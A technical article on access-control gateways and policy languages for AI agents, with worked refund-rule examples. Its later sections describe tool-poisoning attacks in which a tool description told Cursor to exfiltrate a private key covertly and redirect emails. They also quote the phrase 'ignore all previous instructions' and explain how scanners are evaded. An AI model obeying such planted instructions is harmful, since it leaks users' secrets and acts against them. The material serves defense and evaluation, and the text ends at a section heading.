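In Google's tutorial for a database agent, the agent's identity must pass a check by Identity-Aware Proxy at the gateway, and the database then applies its own permissions to the same identity. To keep the example short, the tutorial lets every agent in the project reach everything in the register through the gateway. A company that copied this setting into production would lose much of the benefit of separate identities at the gateway.

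Near the end, with enforcement turned on, the reader asks the agent for a disc jockey's credit card number. The gateway lets the resulting database call through because the agent has permission to query the database, regardless of who typed the question. In *What's new in IAM*, Hemrajani announced a preview of a component that handles users' tokens for agents acting on their behalf, and Google Cloud's audit logs distinguish calls made on a user's behalf from those an agent makes as itself. But a company that relies on the agent's identity alone has to assume that anyone who can talk to the agent can use all of its permissions.

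### Snap's gateway

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, checks both the person and the agent. In November 2025, its engineers demonstrated a workflow that turned a ticket into a proposed code change in about seven minutes. At the time, agents reached tools through a proxy on each engineer's own machine. Most tool servers also ran there, in containers, and some logins expired about once a day. This became a burden with more than ten servers, so Snap moved to a central gateway with a core built by Docker.

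Snap's *MCP Gateway* describes two early failures. One tool server worked on an engineer's machine, but its calls returned "forbidden" errors when they went through the central gateway. The receiving service's logs listed the caller as the tool server's service account instead of the engineer. In another test, an agent on a remote machine proposed a code change for an engineer, and the change appeared under the name of the agent's GitHub app. The second failure is arguably worse because the change went through and left a wrong record, without an error to alert anyone.

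Snap identifies callers with an attestation token that names both the employee or agent that started the request and the agent that calls the tool. Only a few trusted services can get tokens in someone else's name, and each must verify that requester first. For a request from Slack, Snap checks Slack's signature on the message and looks up the sender before it issues the token. Agents can act only as themselves, except for Snap's general-purpose agent, Casper, and a few others on an approved list.

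When a call for a restricted tool arrives, the gateway checks with Snap's authorization service that both the user and the agent have access. An agent with access to one team's tool can't use it for someone outside that team. It can use only the tools Snap has granted it, even if its user has access to more. If the retailer worked this way, a clerk could not get a manager's limit by using an agent with broader access, and a manager's research agent could not issue refunds.

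The limit on the agent matters most when someone has manipulated the agent. Snap's *Casper*, a post from July 2026, emphasizes the limit on the user and promises that Casper can do only what its user can. A senior engineer can do a great deal, and if that were the only rule, an agent misled by a hostile document could do all of it too.

Snap registers each agent as a service account with read-only permissions. Anything more requires a grant, and for a destructive tool, both the agent's team and the tool's owner have to approve the grant. This seems sensible, since the team can judge whether the agent needs the tool and the owner can judge the damage it could do. The process doesn't seem to have slowed Snap much. In summer 2026, a data team built a new tool server and had it running on the gateway within a week, with access for Casper.

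Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, follows a similar principle for its internal tools. Its *WriteGuard* sums it up as "Keep the person, add the agent". Cloudflare also has the developers of each tool server grade their tools by risk. Adding a comment is a "contained write", while merging code or deleting records in bulk is "critical".

Snap decided against keeping credentials for outside products in the gateway, partly because its security team already ran a service that stored and renewed them. When a call goes to an outside product such as Jira, that service adds the user's credentials. Calls to Snap's internal services carry the attestation token instead. Someone who broke into the gateway would therefore not find users' passwords and keys stored there, but might still be able to send requests through it.

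By November 2026, the gateway covered more than 60 tool servers and over 1,100 tools. In the week ending 11 October, people and Casper made about 1.6 million tool calls through it. Automated jobs running under service accounts make several million more each week, reaching roughly 10 million on Snap's chart of weekly traffic. Most calls therefore come from programs acting under their own accounts, and the gateway has no second identity to check for those calls.

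Even when a person is involved, the token identifies only who made the request. Before Casper acts, it reads the Slack thread, the ticket and any linked documents, all of which other people may have written. A call that follows an instruction hidden in a ticket would still carry the engineer's name. The owner of a Casper session can also invite a colleague to help steer it. The session runs under a copy of one user's identity, and Snap's July post doesn't explain whose permissions apply when the colleague gives the instructions.

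### Shared accounts, chains of agents and forged tokens

AWS advises against sharing a service account among several agents, because investigators can't trace an action to a particular agent. A shared account also needs every permission that any of its agents needs. If the stock-checking job shares an account with the refund agent, someone who takes over the job can issue refunds. AWS recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent.

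Identity is also hard to preserve when agents call other agents. TrueFoundry, a gateway vendor, describes a planning agent that calls a research agent, which calls a retrieval agent, which calls three tool servers. By the third call, it is unclear whom the request is for or who may make it. When agents call each other through AWS's runtime, each runs under its own role, with no link from one role to the next. AWS advises developers to put a shared identifier in the messages so that investigators can reconstruct the chain later. AWS's ready-made harness sends similar identifiers to the gateway, but AWS uses them only for monitoring, never for access decisions. A rule can refuse a refund because a clerk started the chain only if the agents also pass on evidence of the user's identity.

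Snap's token preserves the original requester's identity but has no obvious place to record an agent in the middle of a longer chain. On Google's Cloud Run hosting service, the tokens that agents use to call each other are not tied to a certificate by default, according to Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents*. Someone who steals one could use it from another machine, but only to call the service it was issued for. Customers can choose certificate-bound tokens instead.

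*Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, proposes tokens whose permissions can only shrink as agents pass them on. A planning agent that may refund up to $500 could derive a token with a $50 limit for a second agent, but not one with a $600 limit. The tool server could verify the whole chain of tokens without contacting the original issuer. The shrinking permissions would limit the damage from a manipulated agent far down the chain. The draft was still a working document in March 2026.

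All of these methods fail if an attacker controls the token issuer. With the identity provider's signing key, an attacker can create a token for any employee with any role. If the token is for a manager, the gateway will accept it, apply the manager's limit and record the manager's name in the log. An attacker who can edit the function that adds the department claim doesn't need the key. At Snap, an attacker who took over a service allowed to name the requester could pose as any employee, at least within that service's own grants.

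Certificates and short token lifetimes help against an attacker who has copied a token, but not against one who can issue new tokens. After an attacker gains that ability, the company has to replace the signing key, which invalidates every token signed with the old one, and it can no longer rely on the names in its logs from that period. Rules that don't depend on identity still hold, so a $1,000 cap on all refunds would stop a $2,000 refund even if the caller's token were forged.

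## How a written rule becomes an allow or a deny

Once the gateway has identified the caller, the policy engine tests each rule separately and then combines the results into a single decision to allow or deny the call. Products differ in how they combine the results and in what they do when no rule matches. They also differ in which parts of a tool call a rule can read. For example, rules written in Cedar, the language behind Amazon's gateway, can read the amount of a refund, but rules in some other products can't.

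### From the tool list to a schema

A Cedar rule on AWS can refer only to tools and fields that appear in a schema, a machine-readable description of the requests the engine may receive. Nobody has to write the schema, because AWS generates it from the gateway's tool list. Each tool becomes an action, and each of the tool's arguments becomes a field with a fixed type under `context.input`. Under the conversions that AWS lists, the retailer's refund tool would come out like this:

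| Tool list | Cedar schema |
|---|---|
| Tool `process_refund` on the target `RefundTool` | Action `RefundTool___process_refund` |
| `amount`, an integer | `context.input.amount`, type `Long` |
| `orderId`, a string | `context.input.orderId`, type `String` |

True-or-false arguments become `Bool`. A general number, such as a price of 49.99, becomes `Decimal`, which keeps at most four decimal places.

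Whenever someone creates or changes a policy, AWS checks it against the schema of every gateway that uses the engine. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, this check runs whatever validation mode the author chooses. If an author misspells the field as `context.input.ammount`, AWS rejects the rule before it can affect a refund. The check also catches rules with the wrong number of underscores between the target and the tool, since these refer to a tool that doesn't exist. Authors can easily copy this mistake from AWS's documentation, where some examples use two underscores and others use three.

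The check covers names and types, but not what a number represents. If the refund tool took amounts in cents, the condition `amount < 500` would pass the check and limit refunds to $4.99.

AWS also doesn't let rule writers define new kinds of data for rules to use, such as a list of each customer's orders, so a decision can be based on little beyond the request itself.

### Two rules and three requests

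In Cedar, one policy is one rule, and it begins with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`. The part in parentheses, called the scope, sets out which principal, action and gateway the rule covers. A `when` or `unless` clause can then add conditions. The retailer might use these two rules:

```cedar
// Rule 1: refunds below $500
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,  // a caller with an OAuth token
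  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:...:gateway/refund-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

// Rule 2: no refunds outside 9:00-17:00 UTC
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:...:gateway/refund-gateway"
)
unless {
  duration("9h") <= context.system.now.toTime() &&
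  context.system.now.toTime() <= duration("17h")
};
```

The first rule is adapted from an example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. It omits the example's check on the user's name, so any caller with a valid token can refund less than $500. The second rule blocks refunds outside office hours. The symbol `&&` means "and".

Suppose a request for a $450 refund reaches the gateway at 10:30 UTC. The caller, tool and gateway all fit the permit's scope, and the amount is below the $500 limit, so the permit matches. The request also fits the forbid's scope, but 10:30 is within office hours, so the `unless` clause prevents the forbid from matching. Because a permit matches and no forbid does, the engine allows the refund.

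At the same hour of the morning, a request for a $750 refund fails the permit's condition and doesn't match the forbid. The engine still denies it, because no rule permits it.

The third request is again for $450, this time at 18:15. The permit still matches, but 18:15 is outside office hours, so the forbid also matches and overrides the permit.

| Request | Permit below $500 | Forbid outside hours | Decision |
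|---|---|---|---|
| $450 at 10:30 | Matches | No match | Allow |
| $750 at 10:30 | No match | No match | Deny |
| $450 at 18:15 | Matches | Matches | Deny |

The customer with the broken $500 coffee machine would not get a refund at any hour, because 500 is not less than 500. AWS makes this mistake in its own example, which states the requirement as refunds "limited to $500 or less" but writes the condition as `< 500`. The schema check can't catch the mistake because the rule is valid Cedar.

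### The decision rule

Cedar allows a request if and only if at least one permit matches it and no forbid does. If *P* is the set of permits, *F* the set of forbids and *r* the request, then:

allow(*r*) ⇔ (some *p* in *P* matches *r*) and (no *f* in *F* matches *r*)

The order of the rules does not matter, and no rule can refer to another. Adding a permit can only let more requests through, and adding a forbid can only let fewer through. So a central security team can add a company-wide forbid without first reading every permit other teams wrote.

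Authors may find it less obvious that permits are alternatives to each other. AWS publishes an office-hours rule written as a permit. If the retailer put that rule next to the $500 permit, Cedar would allow a $5,000 refund at 10:30 under the office-hours permit and a $450 refund at midnight under the amount permit. To enforce both conditions, the author has to join them in one permit or write one of them as a forbid.

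The `unless` clause on a forbid can mislead in a similar way. "Forbid refunds unless it is between nine and five" sounds like permission to make refunds between nine and five. In Cedar, it only means that the forbid doesn't apply during those hours, and the request still needs a permit. If this forbid were the only policy, Cedar would deny every refund at any hour.

### Whether a rule can read the clock

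AWS's pages are inconsistent about whether a rule can use the current time. AWS's blog post on choosing Cedar shows a rule that uses `context.system.now` to forbid refunds more than 90 days after the order date. But the page on schema constraints lists `context.input` as the only context available, and an older overview lists date and time comparisons as unsupported.

The blog post is right that a rule can use the current time. AWS's *時間型政策支援*, a Chinese-language page on time-based policies, says that AWS adds the current UTC time to each request during evaluation, and includes refund rules that use it. AWS's *Temporal policies* confirms this in English. The other two pages are evidently out of date on this point.

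The Cedar language has no clock. Cedar's design proposal for dates assumes the application running the engine will supply the time with each request. An application could instead supply a ready-made answer, such as an `isWorkingHours` field. The proposal argues against this because part of the rule would then be in the application's code, where an auditor reading the policies wouldn't see it.

The blog's 90-day example has a second problem. It treats the order date in the tool call as a date, but JSON has no date type and AWS's list of conversions doesn't include one. The date would be sent as text and become a `String`. If AWS's list is complete, the example as printed would fail the schema check. The examples on the time-based page all compare the clock with hours or dates written into the rule, never with a date from the call. A retailer can rely on an office-hours rule but should test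 the 90-day rule before depending on it. The refund service may be a better place for the 90-day rule because it has the order date.

AWS's engine works only in UTC and can't convert between time zones. A New York shop that handles refunds from nine to five needs a rule for 14:00 to 22:00 UTC in winter and 13:00 to 21:00 in summer, so somebody has to change the rule twice a year.

### What Cedar leaves out

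Cedar has no loops, no memory of earlier requests and no regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text. AWS argues that a general-purpose language such as Python would be too hard to analyze. A Python program can change other data as it runs and may never finish.

Cedar has no loops or memory, so an evaluation always finishes. AWS says that evaluation takes O(n) time in common cases, so the time grows in proportion to the size of the problem, though AWS doesn't define n. The same request always gets the same answer, but the time is part of the request, so a refund at 16:59 and an otherwise identical one at 17:01 can get different answers. The lack of loops and memory also lets software prove facts about a whole set of rules, for example that a given permit can never match anything.

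AWS's *Limitations* lists the absence of regular expressions without giving a reason, but the reason is probably similar. Some software takes an extremely long time to match certain regular expressions against certain strings, and an attacker may be able to influence the string in a tool call.

Cedar offers the `like` operator instead, with `*` standing for any text, but this is less precise. A token can carry several scopes in one string, separated by spaces, and an AWS example checks for the scope `payment:process` with `like "*payment:process*"`. A token whose only scope was `payment:process-test` would also pass. Matching the exact scope takes four patterns, because it can stand alone or come first, last or in the middle of the string. Cedar also can't require an order number to consist of exactly five digits.

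Standard Cedar's lack of memory is a more serious limitation. It evaluates each request by itself, so ten refunds of $450 each pass the $500 rule. AWS has since built an extension called Dogwood that can take earlier calls in a session into account.

### How many rules fit

AWS limits the size of policies and schemas:

| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| One policy | 10 KB |
| All policies for one resource, such as a gateway, in an engine | 200 KB |
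| Schema for all tools on all gateways attached to an engine | Under 400 KB |
| Policies in one engine | 1,000 |
| Engines in one AWS account | 1,000 |

A company with one busy gateway would reach the 200 KB limit per gateway before the limit of 1,000 policies. AWS's refund example, with its user check and the gateway's full name, takes about 340 characters, so roughly 600 rules of that length would fill the 200 KB.

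Whether a company reaches the schema limit depends on how many tools it has and how complicated their arguments are. AWS has doubled the limit from the 200 KB given in its older overview, but a company with as many tools as Snap, which has more than 1,100, would still have only about 360 bytes per tool if it attached them all to one engine. Tools with complicated arguments could exceed that. AWS advises such customers to remove unused tools or give different gateways their own engines. With separate engines, somebody has to copy any rule that should apply everywhere into each one and keep the copies the same.

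### The refund rule in agentgateway

The open-source gateway agentgateway uses the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions. CEL has no equivalent of `permit` or `forbid`, so agentgateway adds the labels `deny`, `require` and `allow`. Any matching `deny` rule rejects the call, every `require` rule must be true, and if there are any `allow` rules, at least one must match (Jausovec, 2026, *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway*).

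If an operator writes no rules, agentgateway allows every call. If there are only `deny` rules, it allows whatever they don't match. On AWS, an engine with no rules or only forbids blocks every call. Someone tidying up old rules on agentgateway can therefore open every tool on the server by deleting the last `allow` rule, and people may not notice. Deleting the last permit on AWS will be noticed sooner because the agents stop working.

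Whether a rule can read the refund amount depends on where the operator puts it. The most obvious place is a policy called `mcpAuthorization`, which the gateway applies to each tool separately. There, agentgateway's *MCP authorization* lets a rule test the tool's name and the claims in the caller's token, but not the arguments. The retailer could write:

```yaml
mcpAuthorization:
  rules:
  - allow: 'mcp.tool.name == "process_refund"'
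```

This allows refunds of any size. In August 2026, Jausovec advised operators to send calls to an external service if a rule needed the arguments. At the time, agentgateway's *Variables and functions* didn't offer the arguments as a field to rules that apply to a whole route, meaning all the traffic to one address, although such a rule could parse the message body itself. agentgateway has since added the field. A route-level rule for the refund limit could look like this, where `||` means "or" and `!` means "not":

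```yaml
- require: >-
    !has(mcp.tool) ||
    mcp.tool.name != "process_refund" ||
    mcp.tool.arguments.amount < 500
```

The first line of the condition lets through requests that call no tool, such as the request for the tool list. The second lets through calls to other tools, so the amount matters only for refunds. A refund call with no amount fails, because none of the three parts is true. An `allow` rule only for refunds below $500 would block everything else on the route, including the request for the tool list, so the agent would never discover the refund tool.

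The operator can also put the limit in a guardrail, a separate check that can read and rewrite the whole call. According to agentgateway's *About MCP guardrails*, a refused tool call returns a tool result marked as an error, with the operator's own message in it. The agent can then tell the customer about the limit. When `mcpAuthorization` denies a tool, however, the tool appears not to exist.

CEL can do some things that Cedar can't. It supports regular expressions, so a rule could require a five-digit order number. Agentgateway also adds a function that returns a random number, and a rule that used it could allow one call and deny an identical one.

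Agentgateway validates expressions when it loads the configuration, but a value's type can still depend on what the client sends. In an example from its documentation, a rule denies requests when the `x-role` header equals "guest". If a client sends the header twice, the gateway reads it as a list of two values. A list never equals a string, so the deny rule doesn't match and the request goes through. The documentation recommends a way of reading headers that always returns the same type. Cedar's schema prevents this problem for tool arguments by giving each one a fixed type.

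### YAML and Rego in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the library that runs inside the agent's program, accepts rules in YAML, a plain text format for settings. The draft specification, Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), gives each condition exactly three parts, which are a field, an operator and a value. A condition can't join two tests with "and", so a limit that applies only to the refund tool takes two rules:

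```yaml
defaults:
  action: deny
rules:
- name: refund-tool-only
  condition: {field: tool_name, operator: ne, value: process_refund}
  action: deny
  priority: 200
- name: below-500
  condition: {field: arguments.amount, operator: lt, value: 500}
  action: allow
  priority: 100
```

The toolkit checks rules from highest priority to lowest and stops at the first match. The first rule denies every tool whose name is not equal (`ne`) to `process_refund`. A refund call doesn't match that rule, so the toolkit checks the second, which allows amounts less than (`lt`) 500. A $750 refund matches neither rule, so the default applies. To allow an order-lookup tool as well, the retailer has to add a rule with a priority above 200.

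A more natural version, which denies amounts of 500 or more and then allows the refund tool, would allow some calls it should block. When a field is missing, the toolkit treats the condition as false, so a refund call with no amount would not match the deny rule and would be allowed by the next one. An amount sent as text, such as "750", might also be allowed, because the specification leaves comparisons between text and numbers to each implementation.

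The line that sets the default to deny is essential because without it the toolkit allows any call that no rule matches. In Microsoft's post for .NET developers, the same setting appears as `default_action: deny`, and the conditions are whole expressions instead of three separate parts. The draft specification is supposed to cover the .NET version too. An author who copies the line into another version of the toolkit should test that it works, because an engine that ignored it would allow unmatched calls.

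When rules conflict in Cedar, a forbid always wins. By default, the toolkit instead follows the matching rule with the highest priority, so an allow with priority 200 beats a deny with priority 100. Companies can switch to a strategy in which any deny wins when several policies conflict.

The toolkit can also pass the call to an engine that uses Cedar or Rego. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine that many companies already use for other software. If the toolkit passes on the call under the same field names, the refund rule in Rego is short:

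```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.tool_name == "process_refund"
  input.arguments.amount < 500
}
```

Rego joins the lines inside the braces with "and", so both must be true. But the toolkit checks the Rego rules only when no YAML rule matches. If a YAML rule already allows the refund tool, the toolkit never checks the $500 limit in Rego.

The specification is also inconsistent about errors. One part requires the toolkit to try the next engine if a Rego or Cedar engine returns an error, and to apply the default action if they all fail. Another requires it to deny the action if there is an error communicating with an outside engine. A company that keeps its limits in Rego should set the default to deny, which gives the same result under either reading.

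These rules can run outside the agent's program. In *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, Posta (2026) demonstrates this with agentgateway, which sends calls to the toolkit for a decision, so code running beside the agent can't reach the rules. Posta considers engines such as Open Policy Agent well suited to ordinary programs, where a single request contains everything needed for the decision, but argues that an agent can do harm through a series of calls that are each permitted.

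### Refund rules in Azure and Google Cloud

The gateway for Microsoft Foundry uses the XML rules of Azure API Management. Microsoft's examples for Foundry include conditions that read a header, and since the July 2026 revision of MCP the name of the tool is in a header. A company whose agents send that header could at least limit how often they ask for refunds:

```xml
<inbound>
  <base />
  <choose>
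    <when condition='@(context.Request.Headers.GetValueOrDefault("Mcp-Name","") == "process_refund")'>
      <rate-limit-by-key calls="60" renewal-period="60"
        counter-key="@(context.Request.IpAddress)" />
    </when>
  </choose>
</inbound>
```

This allows 60 refund calls a minute from one network address, whatever the amounts. Microsoft doesn't make clear in its Foundry instructions whether a rule can read a tool's arguments. If the tool's designer marked the amount to be copied into a header, a rule might be able to test it there, though the usual doubts about trusting headers would apply.

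Google writes its conditions in CEL, like agentgateway, but gives them different fields. Google Cloud's *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies* lists the name of the tool server, the name of the tool and several labels, such as whether the tool only reads data. It has no field for the value of an argument. The closest Google equivalent of the refund rule allows an agent to use the refund tool for any amount:

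```
destination.agent_registry.mcp_server.name ==
  "projects/PROJECT_ID/locations/LOCATION/mcpServers/refunds" &&
destination.agent_registry.mcp_server.tool.name == "process_refund"
```

Two gateways can therefore use the same language and still differ in whether they can enforce a $500 limit. A buyer should ask which fields the rules can read before asking which language they are written in.

A retailer on Google Cloud could split its refund tool in two, one for refunds below $500 and one for larger refunds. It could then use Google's rules to give most agents access to only the first tool. But the $500 limit would be in the tools' code, so the security team would have to ask the developers to change it. Alternatively, the retailer could connect its own policy engine that can read the arguments, which Google permits for outbound calls.

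Google's labels are more useful for broad limits. An allow rule could have this condition:

```
destination.agent_registry.mcp_server.tool.annotations.read_only_hint == true
```

An agent whose only allow rule lets it look up orders can't refund them. A deny rule overrides an allow rule in Cedar and, as Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* explains, in Google Cloud.

In Google's tutorial *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP*, the gateway reads the tool's name from the message body and looks up its labels, including read-only, in the company's register. Because the labels don't come from the agent's request, the agent can't misrepresent the tool. But the tutorial fills the register with the tool server's own description of its tools. If the server's developer had marked the refund tool as read-only, by mistake or on purpose, the rule above would allow refunds.

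The tutorial uses older field names, such as `iap.googleapis.com/mcp.toolName`, so anyone copying a condition from it should first check which names their gateway accepts.

| Product and language | Can a rule test the amount? | If no rule matches | If an allow and a deny both match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Cedar | Yes | Deny | Deny |
| agentgateway, CEL in `mcpAuthorization` | No | Deny if there are `allow` rules, otherwise allow | Deny |
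| agentgateway, CEL on a route | Yes | Deny if there are `allow` rules, otherwise allow | Deny |
| Microsoft's toolkit, YAML | Yes | Allow, unless the author changes the default | The rule with the higher priority wins |
| Microsoft's toolkit, Rego | Yes, if no YAML rule matches first | The author decides | The author decides |
| Foundry, API Management XML | Unclear; Microsoft's examples don't | Allow | A rejection stands |
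| Google, CEL in access policies | No | Deny | Deny |

### How long a decision takes

Most of the published timings come from Microsoft. When Microsoft (2026) announced its toolkit, it reported that the policy engine took less than 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of decisions. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a guide to the software, gives a median of 0.012 milliseconds for a single rule. Microsoft's post for .NET developers describes delays only as "often sub-millisecond" in local testing with sample workloads, and advises customers to measure their own.

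These figures are for an engine inside the agent's program, so they exclude the network time to reach a gateway. AWS bases its claim that Cedar is fast on the O(n) estimate and gives no measured times. PayPal's median of 4 milliseconds for its whole model gateway is about 40 times Microsoft's upper figure for a decision. The two companies measured different systems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that routing a call through a gateway takes longer than checking it against the rules.

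## Which tools the agent is shown, and what happens when a tool changes

A gateway can apply policy to the list of tools an agent is shown as well as to the agent's calls. If clerks are never allowed to issue refunds, the gateway can leave the refund tool out of the list it sends to a clerk's agent, so the model never receives the tool's name or description.

The gateway still has to check each call when it arrives, because a model can invent a tool name or pick one up from a malicious document. The agent's list of tools can also go out of date. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined twelve common ways of building an agent, and none of them requests the list more than once per session. If an administrator withdraws a clerk's access at noon, an agent that fetched its list in the morning still has the refund tool on it, and only the check on the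 call will stop a refund.

### Tools that the policy would always deny

When the harness asks for the list, there is no refund amount yet for a rule to test. AWS gets around this with partial evaluation, a feature of Cedar that works out as much of a rule as it can from the known facts and leaves the rest open. The gateway omits a tool if the policies would deny every possible call to it. Suppose the only permit for refunds has this condition:

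```cedar
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "manager" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
}
```

For a clerk, the role test fails, so the whole condition is false for any amount and the clerk's agent doesn't see the refund tool. For a manager, the condition reduces to `context.input.amount < 500`. Some calls would satisfy that, so the tool stays on the list. If the manager's agent then requests a $750 refund, the gateway will refuse it, because it evaluates the full rule at each call.

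The filter applies only to tools. MCP servers can also offer prompts (ready-made instructions) and resources (documents or other data). According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the gateway allows all requests for both, whichever mode the policy engine is in. A retailer that hides a customer-lookup tool should therefore make sure the same server doesn't publish the customer records as a resource. The allowlist in Zuplo's *MCP Gateway Public Beta* (2026) covers prompts and resources as well as tools, and blocks direct calls to anything it hides.

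### Filtering compared with instructions

A company could instead show the model every tool and tell it which ones not to use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tests how well that works, using 507 tools for services such as Stripe and GitHub, each tagged with a domain such as payments or analytics. Its 200 tasks tempt an agent from one domain to use a tool from another. A quarter of the tasks ask for the forbidden action outright and a quarter only imply it. Others claim special authority, or put a harmless step before the forbidden one. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

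Each model had to pick one tool from a list of between 71 and 182. In the first condition it got no guidance. In the second, the prompt named every authorized tool and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy removed the unauthorized tools from the list. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose an unauthorized tool.

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Filtered list |
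|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Uppala's abstract attributes the 48% to 68% range to models with explicit instructions, but the results show that it belongs to models with no guidance. False claims of authority worked best on Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the allowlist.

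The zeros follow from the design, because a model that has to pick from a list can't pick a tool that isn't on it. The experiment therefore measures how unreliable the instructions are and provides little evidence about the filter. In practice, the filter depends on accurate tags. If someone tags a refund tool as analytics, the proxy will offer it to every analytics agent.

The other two columns probably overstate the problem for a company using a current model. Qwen and Llama are small models that run on a single graphics card, and Haiku is in Anthropic's smallest tier, although Uppala calls it a frontier model. The models were also forced to choose a tool, even though the best response to many of the tasks was to call none.

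Uppala ran a second experiment in which the models could decline to call a tool. For 100 requests that no authorized tool could satisfy, Haiku called no tool 99% of the time, with or without the filter. Qwen called no tool in 35% of cases with the allowlist in its prompt and in 86% with the filtered list. For Llama the figures were 13% and 29%, so even with the forbidden tools hidden, it called a permitted tool that couldn't satisfy the request in 71% of cases. If the retailer hides the refund tool from such an agent but leaves it a store-credit tool, the agent may issue store credit instead.

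The same experiment included 140 requests that the agent had the right tools for. Compared with the allowlist, filtering raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% and lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. Haiku's barely changed, from 19.3% to 18.6%. The proxy never refused an authorized call, so Qwen's drop came from how the model responded to the shorter tool list. Uppala doesn't explain the drop further.

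The proxy took a median of 1.523 milliseconds to produce a filtered list, and 4.426 milliseconds or less for 99% of 1,000 requests. Database lookups of tools accounted for most of the median time. Measured from the client, the median was 2.781 milliseconds. Everything ran on one machine, so a real network would add to these times. But the delay comes when the harness asks for the list, and a model usually takes at least half a second to respond. Uppala estimates that an allowlist for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens to the prompt in every request.

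### Instructions hidden in a description

Uppala's proxy assumes that the tools on the list are honest. But the model reads free-text descriptions written by whoever runs the tool server. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named attacks through these descriptions "tool poisoning". Its example was a tool called `add`, which adds two numbers. The description told the model to first read the user's private login key, pass it in an extra argument called `sidenote`, and keep quiet about it. The coding assistant Cursor followed these instructions. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window didn't show the key.

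A poisoned description can also change how an agent uses somebody else's tool. In a second test, the description of `add` claimed that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent the user's emails to the attacker through a trusted email tool, even when the user had named another recipient. The attack works even if the agent never calls `add`. A gateway would receive an ordinary call to a permitted email tool, and only a rule about recipients could stop it.

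Newer models resist this much better. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 poisoning attacks against 18 models in each of the twelve setups, with tools that actually executed. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that gave a result. The rate was 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.4% for Claude Fable 5. This suggests that Uppala's figures for instructions would also fall with a stronger model. A run counted as a success if, for example, the agent made a call containing the attacker's address. The planted secret reached the researchers' server in only 12.1% of the successes, but about half of the successful calls went to a dummy tool that couldn't have sent it anywhere.

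The choice of framework, the library used to build the agent, made little difference. Nine of the twelve setups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the twelve contained code meant to check descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organizations, which rejected all five. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already need to control the tool server, and that its documentation treats such servers as trusted. That is a fair description of the design, but the design leaves whoever connects the server to check the descriptions. A gateway is a sensible place to check them because every definition from the servers behind it passes through it.

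A gateway can also show the model fewer tool descriptions. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four gateways that show the agent the full list by default, including those from AWS and agentgateway, with three that make it look up tools as it needs them. The benchmark added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools to the lists. With GPT-5.4, the stronger of the two models tested, both designs did about equally well on ordinary tasks, but indirect attacks succeeded substantially less often when agents had to look up their tools. Almost all of that difference came from attacks through malicious tools. An agent that searches for "refund" may never see a poisoned weather tool. Looking up tools doesn't restrict permissions, though, so a company still needs the filter.

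### Scanning the definitions

The scanner in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit inspects each tool's name, description and input schema. According to Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, the scanner first checks for hidden text, such as invisible characters and HTML comments, and for phrases like "ignore all previous instructions". It then looks for suspicious schemas, such as one with a required field called `system_prompt`. A tool also fails if its name is identical to that of a tool on another server or differs from it by one or two letters. Finally, the scanner compares the tool's definition with an earlier fingerprint of it.

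The scanner is designed to catch deception, so it doesn't flag a dangerous tool with an honest description. In Microsoft's first example, a tool described as "Execute arbitrary shell commands" passes as safe. The policy should determine whether an agent gets such a tool. The built-in detection rules are only samples, and the scanner displays a warning advising customers to load their own in production.

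Attackers can get around pattern matching by rewording their instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they mentioned another tool, as in "Use read_text_file instead". Some of the attacks it missed were in another language, and attacks in Chinese or German that posed as compliance requirements succeeded in 66% of runs. Text hidden in invisible characters, which Microsoft's scanner does look for, never succeeded against any of the models.

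A commercial-style scanner did worse. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's detection rules on 731 sessions in which a tampered tool server had done real harm, and the scanner missed 615. One of the rules matches only set phrases from published attacks, such as "tool will not work unless", so it didn't match a tool description with the instruction that "every read MUST first read" a private key.

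It is unclear how often companies encounter poisoned descriptions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found no overt poisoning. But the scan relied on pattern matching, so it would have missed reworded instructions. Microsoft's incident-response team wrote in June 2026 that attackers were using these techniques against a growing range of company agents, but gave no numbers. Scanning is easy enough to be worth doing, but a clean result is weak evidence that a tool is safe.

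### Approved tools that change later

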